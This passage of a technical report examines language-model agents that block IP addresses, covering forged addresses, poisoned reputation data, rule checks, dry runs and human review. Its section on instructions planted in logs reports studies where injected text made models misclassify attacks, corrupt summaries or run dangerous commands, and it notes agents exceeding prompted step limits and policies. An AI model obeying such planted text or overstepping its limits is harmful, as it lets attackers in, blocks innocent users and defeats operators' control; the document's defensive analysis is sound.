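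Operators can also disguise their software. DataDome, another seller of bot detection, found that bots from the Kimwolf network imitated browsers too poorly to pass several checks combined. A more careful operator might pass them. Browser checks are also of little use outside the web, since a program that guesses passwords for remote logins runs no browser.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model for a similar purpose. *Using machine learning to detect bot attacks that leverage residential proxies* (AminAzad, Vargas and Martinetti) describes operators who move to new addresses until their traffic blends in with that of real users. A language model may be too slow for this job, because it has to decide on a first request before the website replies. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports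 1.9 seconds per verdict for a small language model on one graphics card, a delay that visitors would notice on every page.

### When a correct verdict leads to no block

A system can miss an attack by doing nothing. In Baker's agent, a proposal expires if nobody approves it in time, a failed call postpones the next check by four hours, and all blocking stopped when one model returned empty answers.

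Malformed answers are common enough to plan for. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 130 network tasks each. With a safety instruction in the prompt, five of the 390 answers were unusable, all from the same model. Without that instruction, every answer was usable, but only after software had corrected names or formats in 77% of them. A stricter program might have discarded many of those answers and taken no action.

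An attacker can also cause the failure. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a study of a monitor for planted instructions, includes attacks in which planted text pushes a model to report an expired subscription or a broken server instead of doing its task. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites research that found 16 of 20 popular open-source agents had flaws that could let an attacker exhaust their resources. A limit on blocks has a similar weakness. Five decoy addresses with bad enough reputations would use up the hourly allowance of Baker's agent while the real attacker worked from a sixth.

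Instead of failing open, a system can fail closed, refusing traffic when it breaks or can't decide. Suppose the system from the earlier example, which judges 1,000,000 addresses a day, breaks for an hour. About 41,667 addresses arrive in that time, 42 of them malicious. Failing open lets in all 42, while failing closed blocks them along with 41,625 harmless addresses.

With *L* as the loss from one missed attacker, *d* as the harm from one wrongful block and *b* as the base rate, failing closed does less harm only if

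*L* > *d*(1 − *b*) / *b*

Here *b* is 0.1%, so refusing an address is justified only if a missed attacker does more than 999 times as much harm as a wrongful block. An attacker might do that much harm to a power station's controls, but probably not to a shop. The required ratio is much lower if the system refuses only addresses that have already raised an alert. At least 27% of the Illinois alerts came from attacks, so a ratio of 2.7 would be enough there.

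An attacker who can break the system can get in if it fails open or shut out everyone else if it fails closed. To reduce both risks when the model gives no usable answer, the system can apply a simple counting rule like Fail2ban's, retry the model within minutes and alert a person. It should also record "no answer" separately from "no action". The counting rule still makes its own errors, including bans on shared addresses.

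### Forged source addresses

The sender of a packet writes the source address, and many networks forward the packet without checking it. An attacker can therefore send packets that appear to come from somebody else. Whether the forgery works depends on the protocol. TCP, which carries most web pages and remote logins, opens a connection in three steps:

1. The sender transmits an opening packet that contains a source address.
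2. The server replies to that address and includes a number that is hard to predict.
3. The sender returns an acknowledgement based on that number, and the connection opens.

An attacker who forges an address must guess a 32-bit number to complete a TCP connection, because the server's reply containing that number goes to the address's real owner. The odds of guessing it are about one in 4.3 billion per attempt. But the attacker needs no reply to send a forged opening packet, or a forged packet over UDP, a simpler protocol that doesn't have this exchange.

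A blocker that counts packets with forged source addresses can block whatever address the attacker chooses. If that address belongs to the server that translates website names into addresses for the whole company, blocking it could cut employees off from most of the web. An allowlist can protect such a server, but it can't cover every customer or supplier. Forged packets can also hide a real scan. If an attacker scans from one real address and 99 forged ones, a system that blocks all 100 has a precision of 1%, and one that delays blocking because the evidence is confusing lets the scan continue.

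Baker's agent is partly vulnerable to forged addresses because it picks addresses by their dropped packets, which don't complete a connection. A forger could put any address on the agent's list of 50, but the agent would block it only if the databases also gave it a high score.

The defence is to count only completed connections as evidence against an address. This misses floods of opening packets, which do damage without completing a connection. A network needs another defence against those, such as a limit on total traffic. A completed connection also proves only that something at the address took part. It could be one of 200 customers behind CGNAT, or an innocent person's browser following a hidden link on a malicious page.

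When a website is behind a delivery network such as Cloudflare, every connection comes from the delivery network, which passes on the visitor's address in an HTTP header. If the server accepts that header from anyone, an attacker can put an innocent address in it. The server should accept the header only from the delivery network's own addresses.

### Polluted reputation data

AbuseIPDB and OTX accept reports from their users, so an attacker can file false complaints about an innocent address. Honest users who report attacks automatically can also accuse the wrong address if somebody sends their sensors packets with a forged source address.

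Apurba and colleagues tested pollution of a different kind of reference data. Their system classifies each new connection by giving a language model the five most similar records from a collection of 2,000 labelled examples of past traffic. The team added attack records falsely labelled harmless. Adding one or two had no effect, but at a pollution rate of 30%, the model's F1 score, averaged over ten kinds of traffic, fell from 0.27 to 0.17.

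The defence moves a record down the ranking if its label doesn't match similar records. According to the abstract, the defended system kept 57% of its clean performance at the highest pollution rate, but the undefended system kept 62%. At lower rates the two were nearly equal, so the defence did little or nothing for overall accuracy. Even on clean data, the language model did much worse than an XGBoost classifier, which scored 0.68 on the same connections, so the experiment is weak evidence about good detectors. Apurba and colleagues tested only attackers who hide, not harmless traffic falsely labelled as an attack, which is how an outsider would cause a wrongful block.

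The same study gives stronger support for corroboration, which means requiring several sources to agree. When the model received a single record that contained a planted instruction, the instruction changed 35% to 55% of its verdicts. When the model also received four clean records, the share fell to between 0.6% and 2.4%.

Corroboration works only if the attacker can't also write to the other sources. Reputation services may copy from each other or count the same complaints, so three bad ratings can come from one false report. An organisation's own record of a completed connection is harder for an outsider to falsify. Requiring both that record and a bad external rating would prevent many wrongful blocks, but it would also miss attackers who use home IP addresses with no history.

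### Instructions planted in logs

Attackers write much of what a security log contains, including the web address they request, the browser name they send and the username they try. In prompt injection, they put text in these fields that the model treats as an instruction. They don't need access to the defender's systems, because the server logs their requests.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each of 48 combinations of attack, defence and task, the study used 200 artificial log entries and planted text in the 120 malicious ones. The model had to classify entries, summarise them or recommend a response. An attack succeeded if the model called the entry harmless, left out or played down the malicious activity, or recommended doing nothing.

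Telling the model to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification. With no defence in place, false claims of authority made the model classify 68% of malicious entries as harmless, and text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a false conclusion, corrupted 96% of summaries.

The average attack success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with the strongest one. These averages include attacks that almost never work, but a real attacker would choose one that works, so the table gives the success rate of the best attack in each case.

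| Defence | Average, all attacks and tasks | Best attack on classifications | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 17% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking and a keyword filter | 13% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking and a fixed set of answers | 12% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The fixed set of answers has the lowest average, but for classifications the attacker's best option works better against it than against marking alone. The weakness of summaries matters for agents like Baker's, in which one model's summary becomes part of another model's evidence. If the first model reads text from outsiders, a claim planted in that text can reach the second model as if it were the first model's own finding.

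Newer models are less likely to follow commands planted in logs, but their rates vary. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave eight models tools to investigate and fix problems. Llama 3.3 70B carried out the planted command word for word in 86% of trials, GPT-4o in 53%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none of 160. When the models were instructed to investigate but fix nothing, Llama still followed the planted command in 30% of trials, and no other model did so in more than 2%.

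Detecting an attack didn't always prevent harm. Claude Sonnet detected the planted text in 72% of trials but ran a different dangerous command of its own in 19%. On harmless logs, Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials and Claude Opus in 18%. Shah identified dangerous commands by pattern matching, which may have misclassified some.

Microsoft's commercial filter flagged only one of the 32 planted texts and Google's flagged none, although both caught those texts when they appeared outside the log. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) also got past several filters when they manipulated the monitoring data used by agents that maintain computer systems. *A Survey on Agentic Security* reports that their attacks succeeded 90% of the time on average against agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

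Pandey and Bhujang measured only how often planted text hides an attack, and Shah's commands concerned cloud systems. Neither measured how often planted text gets an innocent address blocked. This could happen in any program that, like Baker's printed code, blocks whatever address the model's answer contains, because planted text could change that address.

An attacker can deceive a model without giving it any instructions. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, study models that examine seized computers, where a suspect or a third party who wants to frame somebody may have planted the evidence. They point out that filters look for instructions and therefore miss false statements that the model is only meant to believe. In one experiment they cite, however, comments claiming that somebody had already checked a program's code didn't significantly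 change the verdicts of eight models.

They also warn that a commercial product sends the same prompts for every customer, so an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it. The same would apply to a blocking product.

### Keeping planted text away from the firewall

It is safer to assume that planted text will sometimes manipulate the model, and to limit what the model can then do. Shayoni and colleagues compared several defences on 240 attacks. Without any defence, the three models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacks. Warnings in the prompt reduced this to between 18% and 26%, and a second model that checked each proposed action without seeing the planted text reduced it to 10%. The warnings worked much better on some models than on others. With the most effective warning, Qwen2.5-7B still chose an unsafe action in 49% of attacks, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 1%.

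The only defence with no failures was ordinary code that allowed a major change only if a separate approval record matched the change, the device and the time. It stopped all 240 attacks, which puts its true failure rate below about 1.6%, and allowed all 30 legitimate changes. Banning the tool for making changes stopped most attacks but also blocked all 30 legitimate changes.

The result assumes that attackers can't alter the approval records. It also applies only partly to IP blocking, because no trusted record lists which addresses are malicious. Code can check that a block covers a single address, that the address completed a connection to the network, and that the firewall's own records contain the activity the model describes, but it can't check whether the model judged that activity correctly.

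Another option is to remove outsiders' text before the model reads the log. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* proposes a filter called AIOpsShield, which uses the fixed structure of monitoring data to find and remove text that users can write. In the team's own tests, it reliably stopped the attacks without harming the agent's normal work. Such a filter would remove little useful evidence for an agent that judges addresses by ports, times and numbers of failures, but much more for one that judges web requests, where the attacker's text is often the main evidence of the attack.

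## Testing a proposed block before it takes effect

Before a proposed block reaches the firewall, software can check whether the rule is well formed and whether it would cut off a service the organisation knows it needs. Both checks take well under a second and use only the rule and a few lists. Software could also test whether the address is malicious, but the model has already tried to judge that, and a program that could do so reliably would make the model unnecessary. Most automatic checks therefore cover only the rule's form and its effect on known services.

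Syntactically valid firewall rules can still block legitimate traffic. Samdaliri and Yao give an example with three iptables lines, which accept encrypted web traffic, accept traffic from the company's own addresses, and drop everything else. The firewall applies the first line that matches. If a model put the drop line first, the rules would load without an error and block everyone.

Published success rates for models that write rules often measure only whether the rules have a valid form, not whether they target an attacker. Samdaliri and Yao cite NetPrompt, a tool that turns written instructions into network rules. Up to 60% of its rules were valid when the prompt contained no examples, and 92% when it contained a few. Abdennebi, Kara and colleagues (2026) report in *LanG* that live detection engines could use more than 91% of the rules their fine-tuned models wrote, but a person must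 still approve the rules before deployment.

### The checks in PACE

PACE, the design by Samdaliri and Yao, starts from a suspicious connection on one computer. The prompt describes the program that opened the connection, the address and port it contacted, its behaviour, recent connections and the existing rules. It tells the model to block only the minimum. A typical answer includes

`"action": "DROP", "target": {"ip": "203.0.113.45", "port": 22, "proto": "tcp"}`

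along with an identifier and a written justification. Because the rule specifies port 22, it would stop remote logins but not web traffic, so it is narrower than the blocks that Baker's agent makes.

A program then compares the rule with what the organisation has recorded about its network. This context check counts violations of five kinds:

- blocking a port that an essential protocol uses
- blocking an essential service, identified by its address and port
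- blocking an address from which administrators manage the network
- using a wildcard, which matches any address or port
- conflicting with an existing rule against a malicious range

Rules that pass go on to a second program, which tests five invariants, conditions that must hold whatever the model writes:

1. No rule blocks an essential service.
2. No two rules contradict each other.
3. Every packet gets exactly one decision.
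4. Chains of rules that depend on one another come to an end within a set depth.
5. An earlier, verified set of rules exists that the system can return to.

If a rule fails, the program sends the model a list of the violations and advice on fixing them. For example, it might report that two rules have the same priority but one allows port 22 on 198.51.100.1 and the other blocks it, and suggest giving one a higher priority.

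Samdaliri and Yao ran 1,000 rules written by ChatGPT-5 through a prototype, and 963 passed at the first attempt. They don't report how many of the other 37 could have been repaired using the feedback. They attribute the rejections mainly to the limit on chain depth, but their results table implies that more rules failed the context check. The table shows that 97.7% passed that check, so 23 failed it, and another 14 failed on chain depth. Their explanation may cover only failures of the invariants.

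The difference matters because a chain that is too deep is a structural fault, while the context check mostly tests for rules that would cut off something important. If an agent that proposed 120 blocks a day failed the context check at the same rate, it would fail nearly three times a day. Samdaliri and Yao also observe that no rule violated the invariant on essential services, and they credit the prompt. But the context check covers the same services and runs first, so it would already have removed any rule that blocked one.

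The prototype ran in a simulation on a laptop. Samdaliri and Yao did not build the part that would enforce the rules in the operating system's kernel, test the rules on live traffic, or check whether the blocked addresses were malicious. The pass rate would have been the same if all 963 accepted rules had targeted innocent people. For example, if 203.0.113.45 belonged to a customer who uploads files over port 22 every night, the rule blocking it would still pass every check as long as the site allows blocks on that port. The address is not on any list, and the rule is narrow and does not contradict anything.

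The result depends on what the organisation puts on its lists. The paper uses a block on port 22 of 10.0.0.1 as an example of a rule that PACE enforces and, elsewhere, of one that it rejects. Both can be right, because one organisation may list that service as essential and another may not.

Samdaliri and Yao also argue that rules which pass separately remain safe together, so the system needn't recheck the whole set after each addition. But two consistent sets can conflict when combined, because one may allow a connection that the other drops. Harm to people also adds up, since 256 single-address blocks could each pass and together shut out a whole range.

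### Constraints in a prompt and in code

PACE gives the model instructions and then has code check the result. As *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains, a prompt makes forbidden actions less likely but cannot stop one that the model proposes anyway. Code between the model and the firewall refuses a forbidden block whether the model misinterpreted the evidence, failed to apply the instruction or followed text planted by an attacker.

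*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) measured how often instructions fail. Without a written policy, Claude Sonnet 5 carried out forbidden actions in more than 98% of the test cases designed to contain a threat. With the policy in its prompt, it still did so in 13% to 15%. A second model used as a guard did little better. General-purpose models let through between 10% and 17% of such actions, and a guard trained for the task let through about 8%. The model was very likely to break the policy in these test cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

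Prompted limits on quantity fail in the same way. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared two sets of coding agents, one with limits in the surrounding software and one with limits only in the prompt. One agent whose prompt limited it to 30 steps took 67. A cap on blocks per hour therefore belongs in code that counts the blocks. The system in *Building Convergence* enforces its cap this way, but code does not enforce some of the other "hard constraints" in its prompt.

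Checks in code need not slow an agent down much. In tests on airline and retail customer service, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that the checks changed average running time by less than 7% and the cost of model calls by less than 4%. In some cases described in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), an agent even completed more tasks because code refused an action that would have left the records in a state the agent couldn't repair. A blocking agent could make a similar mistake by blocking the address it uses to manage the firewall, because it could then no longer remove the block.

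But code enforces only the rules written into it. *NOMOS* (2026) cites AgentSpec, a system for which a language model wrote safety rules for robots and similar agents. The rules had a precision of 96% but a recall of 71%, so they missed nearly three in ten of the cases they should have caught. A model asked to list an organisation's essential services could leave out a similar share, so somebody who knows the network should check the list. The checking code can also contain errors. Samdaliri and Yao acknowledge that PACE's guarantees depend on a correct verifier and a complete set of invariants.

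### Writing an allowlist

The simplest such constraint is an allowlist. It should include the addresses of DNS servers, administrators, backup and monitoring systems, payment processors, and any content delivery network between visitors and the website.

The code has to check whether a proposed block overlaps any allowlist entry, not just whether it matches one exactly. If the allowlist contains 203.0.113.45 and the model proposes to block 203.0.113.0/24, an exact-match test would miss the conflict, even though the block covers the protected address. The allowlist also needs both the IPv4 and IPv6 addresses of each service, and somebody has to update it when a supplier's addresses change.

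An allowlist can also be a firewall rule that accepts certain traffic, but then its position matters. Google Cloud Armor, which protects websites hosted on Google's cloud, applies the first rule that matches. Google Cloud's *Adaptive Protection overview* recommends placing a new blocking rule above the existing rules that allow traffic, so that they don't let through traffic it should block. Any allowlist rule must then go above the new blocking rule, or it will have no effect on traffic that the blocking rule matches.

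An allowlist that covered all of Google's or Microsoft's addresses would protect attackers who rent servers there, so it is better to list particular services. An attacker may also take over a listed machine, so if the model flags one, the system should alert a person instead of ignoring the verdict. An allowlist can't cover visitors the organisation doesn't know.

### Dry runs

A dry run shows which of those unknown visitors the system would have blocked. Google Cloud calls this "preview mode" and strongly recommends it for new rules. The firewall logs each request the rule would have stopped but lets it through.

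Operators can test the whole blocker by running it for several weeks without enforcing its blocks, then investigating a random sample of the addresses it would have blocked. This is more practical than previewing every block for an hour, because an intruder may move to a second machine within half an hour. If 6 out of 200 sampled addresses are harmless, about 3% of the blocks would be wrongful, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 1% to 6.5%. The sample should be drawn from addresses rather than verdicts, because an address that remains unblocked can collect dozens of verdicts in a day.

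Because a proposed block doesn't yet stop traffic, investigators can see what each address does next. If an address flagged for password guessing logs in on the sixth attempt and repeats last month's order, the flag was probably wrong.

A dry run cannot show effects that occur only after a real block. In *Building Convergence*, past blocks push the model toward longer ones, but a dry run would not reveal this because only live blocks count as past blocks. It would also have missed the fault that lost 19 of 20 approved addresses while the agent was writing to the firewall. Attackers who aren't blocked have no reason to change address, so dry-run results overstate how many a live system would stop.

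### Replay on recorded traffic

Replay applies a new rule to recorded traffic, which takes far less time than a dry run. Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu (2026) used replay in *RULEAUTOPILOT* to test rules that a language model wrote for Suricata, a program that inspects the contents of traffic. These rules look for signs such as a suspicious domain name, and the system avoids rules based only on an IP address. The results therefore don't measure IP blocking, but the same procedure could test a block.

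The system, RuleAutoPilot, first loads each rule into Suricata to check its syntax. It then replays the malware traffic from which the model derived the rule, and the rule must raise an alert. Finally, it replays 600 recordings of harmless programs, and the rule must not raise one. If a rule fails, the system tries to repair it up to three times, using predefined corrections or the model's help, and repeats the checks.

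The table shows results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 1,296 malware recordings. The false positive rate is the share of harmless recordings in which the rules raise at least one alert. F1 measures how closely the alerts match the alerts from rules written by experts.

| Checks applied | Rules that load | Rules that fire on their own malware | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
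| None | 81.8% | 72.1% | 0.091% | 0.443 |
| Syntax | 85.2% | 71.5% | 0.091% | 0.456 |
| Syntax and malware replay | 85.2% | 80.9% | 0.128% | 0.537 |
| Syntax, malware and harmless replay | 85.3% | 81.1% | 0.006% | 0.539 |

Testing the rules on malware raised the false positive rate by about 40%, probably because some repairs broadened rules to make them fire. Testing them on replayed harmless traffic then cut the rate to about a twentieth without reducing detection. A developer who tunes a blocker only on attacks may likewise make it too broad without noticing.

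The 0.006% figure is an average over the malware recordings, each with its own set of rules. An appendix that pools the results gives 0.082% for the same configuration, about 14 times as much, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Both figures are for one set of rules at a time. If an organisation deployed all the sets together, up to 8% of harmless recordings would raise an alert at the lower rate, and at the higher rate each harmless recording would set off about one set on average.

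The harmless recordings also differ from an organisation's real traffic, because they come from programs running in a sandbox, an isolated test machine with no customers or employees. Ur Rehman and colleagues built a filter that removes familiar background traffic before passing the rest to the model. They built it using all 981 of their main harmless recordings, including the 200 on which they later measured false positives, so the test was not fully independent.

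Another of their results shows that such a test can miss a lot. Claude Opus 5 wrote rules for 200 malware recordings, once in RuleAutoPilot and once in Claude Code, a general coding tool. All the remaining rules had passed the same replay on harmless recordings, yet those from RuleAutoPilot alerted on 1.5 times as many connections as the experts' rules, and those from Claude Code on 11 times as many. Many of the extra alerts were for background traffic in the malware recordings. The harmless recordings evidently didn't represent that traffic well enough.

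The team also gave the system 191 harmless recordings from another source to test whether it would flag harmless traffic. *HIDBench* did not test this. The filter removed all the traffic from 126 recordings, and the model wrote a rule for one of the other 65, in which a program used an outdated form of encryption. The system failed more often on malware. For 306 of the 1,296 malware recordings, it produced either no valid rule or only rules that missed all the relevant traffic.

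Testing a proposed IP block against past traffic requires only a record of earlier connections. Code can look up the address and list any successful logins, completed orders or employee sessions that the block would have stopped. If it finds any, it can hold the block until a person decides whether to apply it. But an attacker with a stolen password also leaves successful logins, so a successful login shouldn't guarantee that an address stays open.

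Finding no customer visits in the record proves little if the record is short. Suppose a customer visits about once a week at random times. The chance that the record contains no visit is 87% if it covers one day, 37% if it covers a week and 1.4% if it covers 30 days. But longer records can be out of date, because the address may have belonged to somebody else three weeks ago.

Replaying past behaviour before deployment still seems uncommon. *NOMOS* compares several systems that turn written policies into code for AI agents, and none in its main comparison does this.

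### Estimating how much ordinary traffic a rule would hit

Adaptive Protection, a feature of Google Cloud Armor, estimates what a rule would block before the rule takes effect. It uses machine-learning models of web traffic, not a language model. According to Google Cloud, it spends at least an hour learning what is normal for each service, then watches for unusual surges. When it detects one, it proposes a rule and estimates what percentage of normal traffic the rule would block, for the service under attack and for all services under the same set of rules. In one sample alert, the proposed rule would block 95% of the attack and 0.1% of normal traffic.

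These percentages have to be combined with the size of the attack. If a rule matches a share *a* of the attack traffic and a share *h* of the harmless traffic, and the attack is *k* times as large as the harmless traffic, then the share of blocked requests that belong to the attack is

*ak* / (*ak* + *h*)

Another of Google's examples is a rule to block requests that claim to come from a certain website. These requests make up 60% of the attack and 1% of normal traffic, and 95% of them are malicious. These figures imply that the attack is about 32% as large as the normal traffic. If it were only 1% as large, 37.5% of the requests matching the rule would be malicious.

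The owner can let Adaptive Protection apply its rules automatically. According to Google Cloud's *Automatically deploy Adaptive Protection suggested rules*, a rule is applied by default only if the service's load exceeds 0.8, confidence exceeds 0.5, and the rule affects less than 1% of normal traffic. The action against an identified attacker ends after two hours. Google's overview also recommends 0.5 as a starting threshold for alerting people, because a low threshold avoids missed warnings. An owner who uses 0.5 for both therefore relies on the load and traffic conditions to make automatic blocking more cautious than alerting.

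The 1% limit helps stop rules that are far too broad, but it can't protect individuals. On a site with 100,000 equally active visitors, a shared address with 200 of them accounts for 0.2% of the traffic, so a rule blocking it would pass, as would one blocking a single household. The limit also applies to each rule separately, so ten rules that each affect 0.9% of normal traffic could together stop up to 9% of it. An owner who cares more about how many people are blocked than how many requests could instead count the customer accounts that recently used an address and set a limit on that number.

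The estimate also assumes that the next hour's harmless visitors will resemble past ones. When a news story sends a surge of thousands of new readers to a small site, the record of normal traffic doesn't include them, so a rule that blocks them may appear to do almost no harm. Google acknowledges that not every surge is an attack. It lets site owners report errors and uses those reports to train the models.

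### Looking for attacks among the allowed traffic

All these tests start from a rule the system has proposed, so they can't find attackers it didn't propose to block. To estimate how many attacks the system misses, someone has to investigate a random sample of the traffic it allowed.

A plain random sample of unblocked addresses is rarely enough to find missed attacks. In the earlier example, the system left 989,060 addresses unblocked in a day, and 50 of them were malicious. A sample of 1,000 would have a 95% chance of containing none of the 50. A 95% chance of finding at least one would require a sample of about 59,000. If the investigator also wrongly judges one harmless address in 1,000 to be malicious, a sample of 1,000 will produce about one false discovery, roughly 20 times the expected number of real ones.

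It is more efficient to divide the addresses into groups and investigate a larger share of the suspicious ones. If group *i* has *N*ᵢ addresses and an investigation of *n*ᵢ of them finds *x*ᵢ attackers, the estimated number of missed attackers is the sum over all groups of

*N*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ

Suppose 10,000 unblocked addresses raised an alert or came close to the blocking threshold. Investigators check 500 of them and find two attackers, which implies about 40 in that group. They then check 500 of the other 979,060 addresses and find none. With 950 attackers correctly blocked and an estimated 40 missed, the system's recall appears to be 96%. But finding none in 500 is also consistent with a true rate of 0.6% in the large group, which would mean about 5,900 more missed attackers and a recall of 14%. The samples give a fair idea of how many attackers the system misses among suspicious addresses,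 but almost no idea of how many it misses in the large group, where the four Illinois attacks that left no usable alert would have been.

The owner can narrow this range by staging attacks from known test addresses and counting how many the system catches, though this tests only the kinds of attack the testers think of. Rechecking allowed addresses a few weeks later also helps, because some of them may by then be listed as malicious in databases or incident reports.

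### How a block hides the evidence against itself

Wrongful blocks are harder to detect than missed attacks. An attacker whom the system lets in may do something that reveals the mistake, but an innocent person whom it blocks can't log in, place an order or do anything else that would show that the block was wrong. The firewall drops the first packet of each connection, so after the block the log contains only dropped packets from that address.

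Those packets can even look like further evidence of wrongdoing. A computer that gets no reply to its opening packet sends it again several times. If a browser tries three connections per page load and sends five packets for each, loading the page four times produces 60 dropped packets. That many within an hour is enough for a suggested one-week block under the prompt in *Building Convergence*.

Automatic estimates of harm can have the same gap. According to Google Cloud, Adaptive Protection doesn't count requests that a Cloud Armor rule has already rejected. Wrongly blocked people are therefore missing from the traffic it measures. If the block lasts long enough, a later estimate may show that blocking them affects hardly any normal traffic.

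To keep some evidence, the system can leave a small random share of its proposed blocks unenforced and watch what those addresses do. In the earlier example, exempting 1% of the 10,940 addresses blocked each day would leave about 109 open. Some 100 of them would be harmless, so the owner could discover within a day that most of the blocks were wrongful. However, nine or ten attackers would also get through each day, on top of the 50 that the system already misses. For a blocker with 90% precision, the same 1% would include only about one harmless address a day, and a reliable estimate of the share of wrongful blocks would take weeks. An owner could reasonably accept the extra attackers on a shop's public pages but not on the remote login to a hospital's servers.

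Websites can take the less risky step of challenging suspicious visitors instead of refusing them. Google Cloud, for example, lets site owners redirect these visitors to a reCAPTCHA challenge, a test meant to tell people from programs. If many visitors from an address pass, a block on it would probably have shut out real people. Attackers can pay people to solve such tests, so a pass doesn't clear the address, but it gives owners evidence they wouldn't get by blocking the address outright.

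## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Automatic tests can't show whether the model judged an address correctly, so vendors advise customers to leave important decisions to people. Samdaliri and Yao quote Google Cloud's advice to keep "humans in the loop for critical decisions" and report that Microsoft also stresses human oversight. A reviewer's ability to correct mistakes depends on which blocks they see and when they see them.

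### Three approval arrangements

If a person approves every block, nobody loses access until a reviewer agrees. This offers the most protection against wrongful blocks, but every real attacker keeps access while the proposed block awaits review.

When a person approves only uncertain blocks, as with the score bands in Baker's agent, the system applies the rest immediately. Review can then prevent wrongful blocks only among the uncertain ones, and only those wait for approval.

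If a person reviews blocks afterwards, attackers gain no time. The reviewer can't prevent a wrongful block but can shorten it.

In all three arrangements, reviewers see only the addresses that the model selects for blocking, so they don't find attackers it classified as harmless. Prior approval can let more attackers in, because a reviewer may reject a correct block or never answer.

The earlier example produced 10,940 proposed blocks a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take 547 hours, which is a day's work for about 68 people working eight hours without a break. Sending only 5% of the proposals to people reduces the work to about 27 hours, enough for three or four people.

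The three-minute review time is an assumption. Participants in the experiments described below took between 16 seconds and about a minute per case, but they did not have to gather the evidence themselves. At 20 seconds each, the 10,940 proposals would still take 61 hours to review.

Proposals also have to queue. If they arrive at random at an average of *λ* an hour, and one reviewer can handle *μ* an hour, the simplest queueing model gives an average time from proposal to decision of

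1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

If each review takes three minutes, *μ* is 20 an hour. With 15 proposals an hour, the average time from proposal to decision, including the wait, is 12 minutes. With 18, it is 30 minutes, slightly longer than the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports. At 20 or more, the queue grows without limit. An organisation that wants fast approvals therefore has to pay for reviewers who are idle much of the time.

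In Canale's simulation, when a person reviewed every alert, the system contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and needed 76 reviews a day. When the system acted by itself at a confidence of 0.8 or more, the median fell to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to six a day, but it contained only 17 attacks. About two of its 16 daily actions were wrongful. The reviewers were also simulated, so the results depend on Canale's assumptions about their speed and accuracy.

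### Confident errors never reach the reviewer

In Canale's simulation, raising the confidence threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced wrongful actions only from 2 in 16 to 1.3 in 14 (about 13% to 9%), because most of the errors had high confidence scores.

In the worked example, people review 5% of the proposed blocks. Even if all of those were wrongful and the reviewers rejected every one, the system would still make 9,443 wrongful blocks a day, and precision would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

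Canale also tested a confidence threshold as a safeguard against missed attacks. A small Gemini model that could dismiss any alert dismissed 17 of 39 detected attacks. It still dismissed 11 when dismissal required a self-reported confidence of at least 90% and a risk score below 0.9 from earlier stages. Several of Canale's fine-tuned models gave 90% confidence for every answer because every training example had that value, so the threshold couldn't separate good answers from bad ones.

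*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes an alternative that checks a model's proposed actions for consistency with the system's constraints and with predictions of what would happen next. When consistency is low, it holds the actions back and gathers outside feedback. This can catch unstable answers, but a model that repeats the same mistake may still pass the check.

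Another option is to choose cases for review by fixed rules that don't involve the model. In Canale's recommended design, such rules sent 102 of 127 detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 that depended on the model, although it lost four attacks in three later simulations. A blocker could likewise send a person every proposed block that covers a shared address, a whole range, or an address from which a customer recently logged in.

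Since no routing rule catches everything, people should also review a random sample of the automatic blocks. Reviewing 100 blocks takes five hours. In the worked example, about 91 of the 100 would be wrongful, and a careful reviewer would notice the problem within the first hour. If only 1% of blocks were wrongful, a sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no wrongful blocks, so the team would have to combine several days' samples.

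### Experiments with analysts

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. A reviewer who approves a wrongful block makes an error of commission. Over-reliance was also a central concern in interviews with 25 security practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

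The closest experiment to reviewing IP blocks tested how analysts judge phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's AI agent, another saw the emails in the agent's order but not its verdicts, and a control group worked without the agent.

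The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two false verdicts in each queue and presented them as the agent's. One marked a harmless email as malicious and the other marked a malicious email as harmless, each with a plausible explanation. The table gives the share of analysts' judgements that matched the agent's verdict, whether or not the analysts could see it.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without the agent |
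|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Harmless", wrong | 46% | 17% |

Wrong "harmless" verdicts raised analysts' miss rate from 17% to 46%. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no statistically significant effect, and Bono concludes that analysts did not accept them without question. But each analyst saw only one such verdict, so the data can't rule out a 20-percentage-point increase in false alarms. Microsoft also makes the agent that produced the verdicts.

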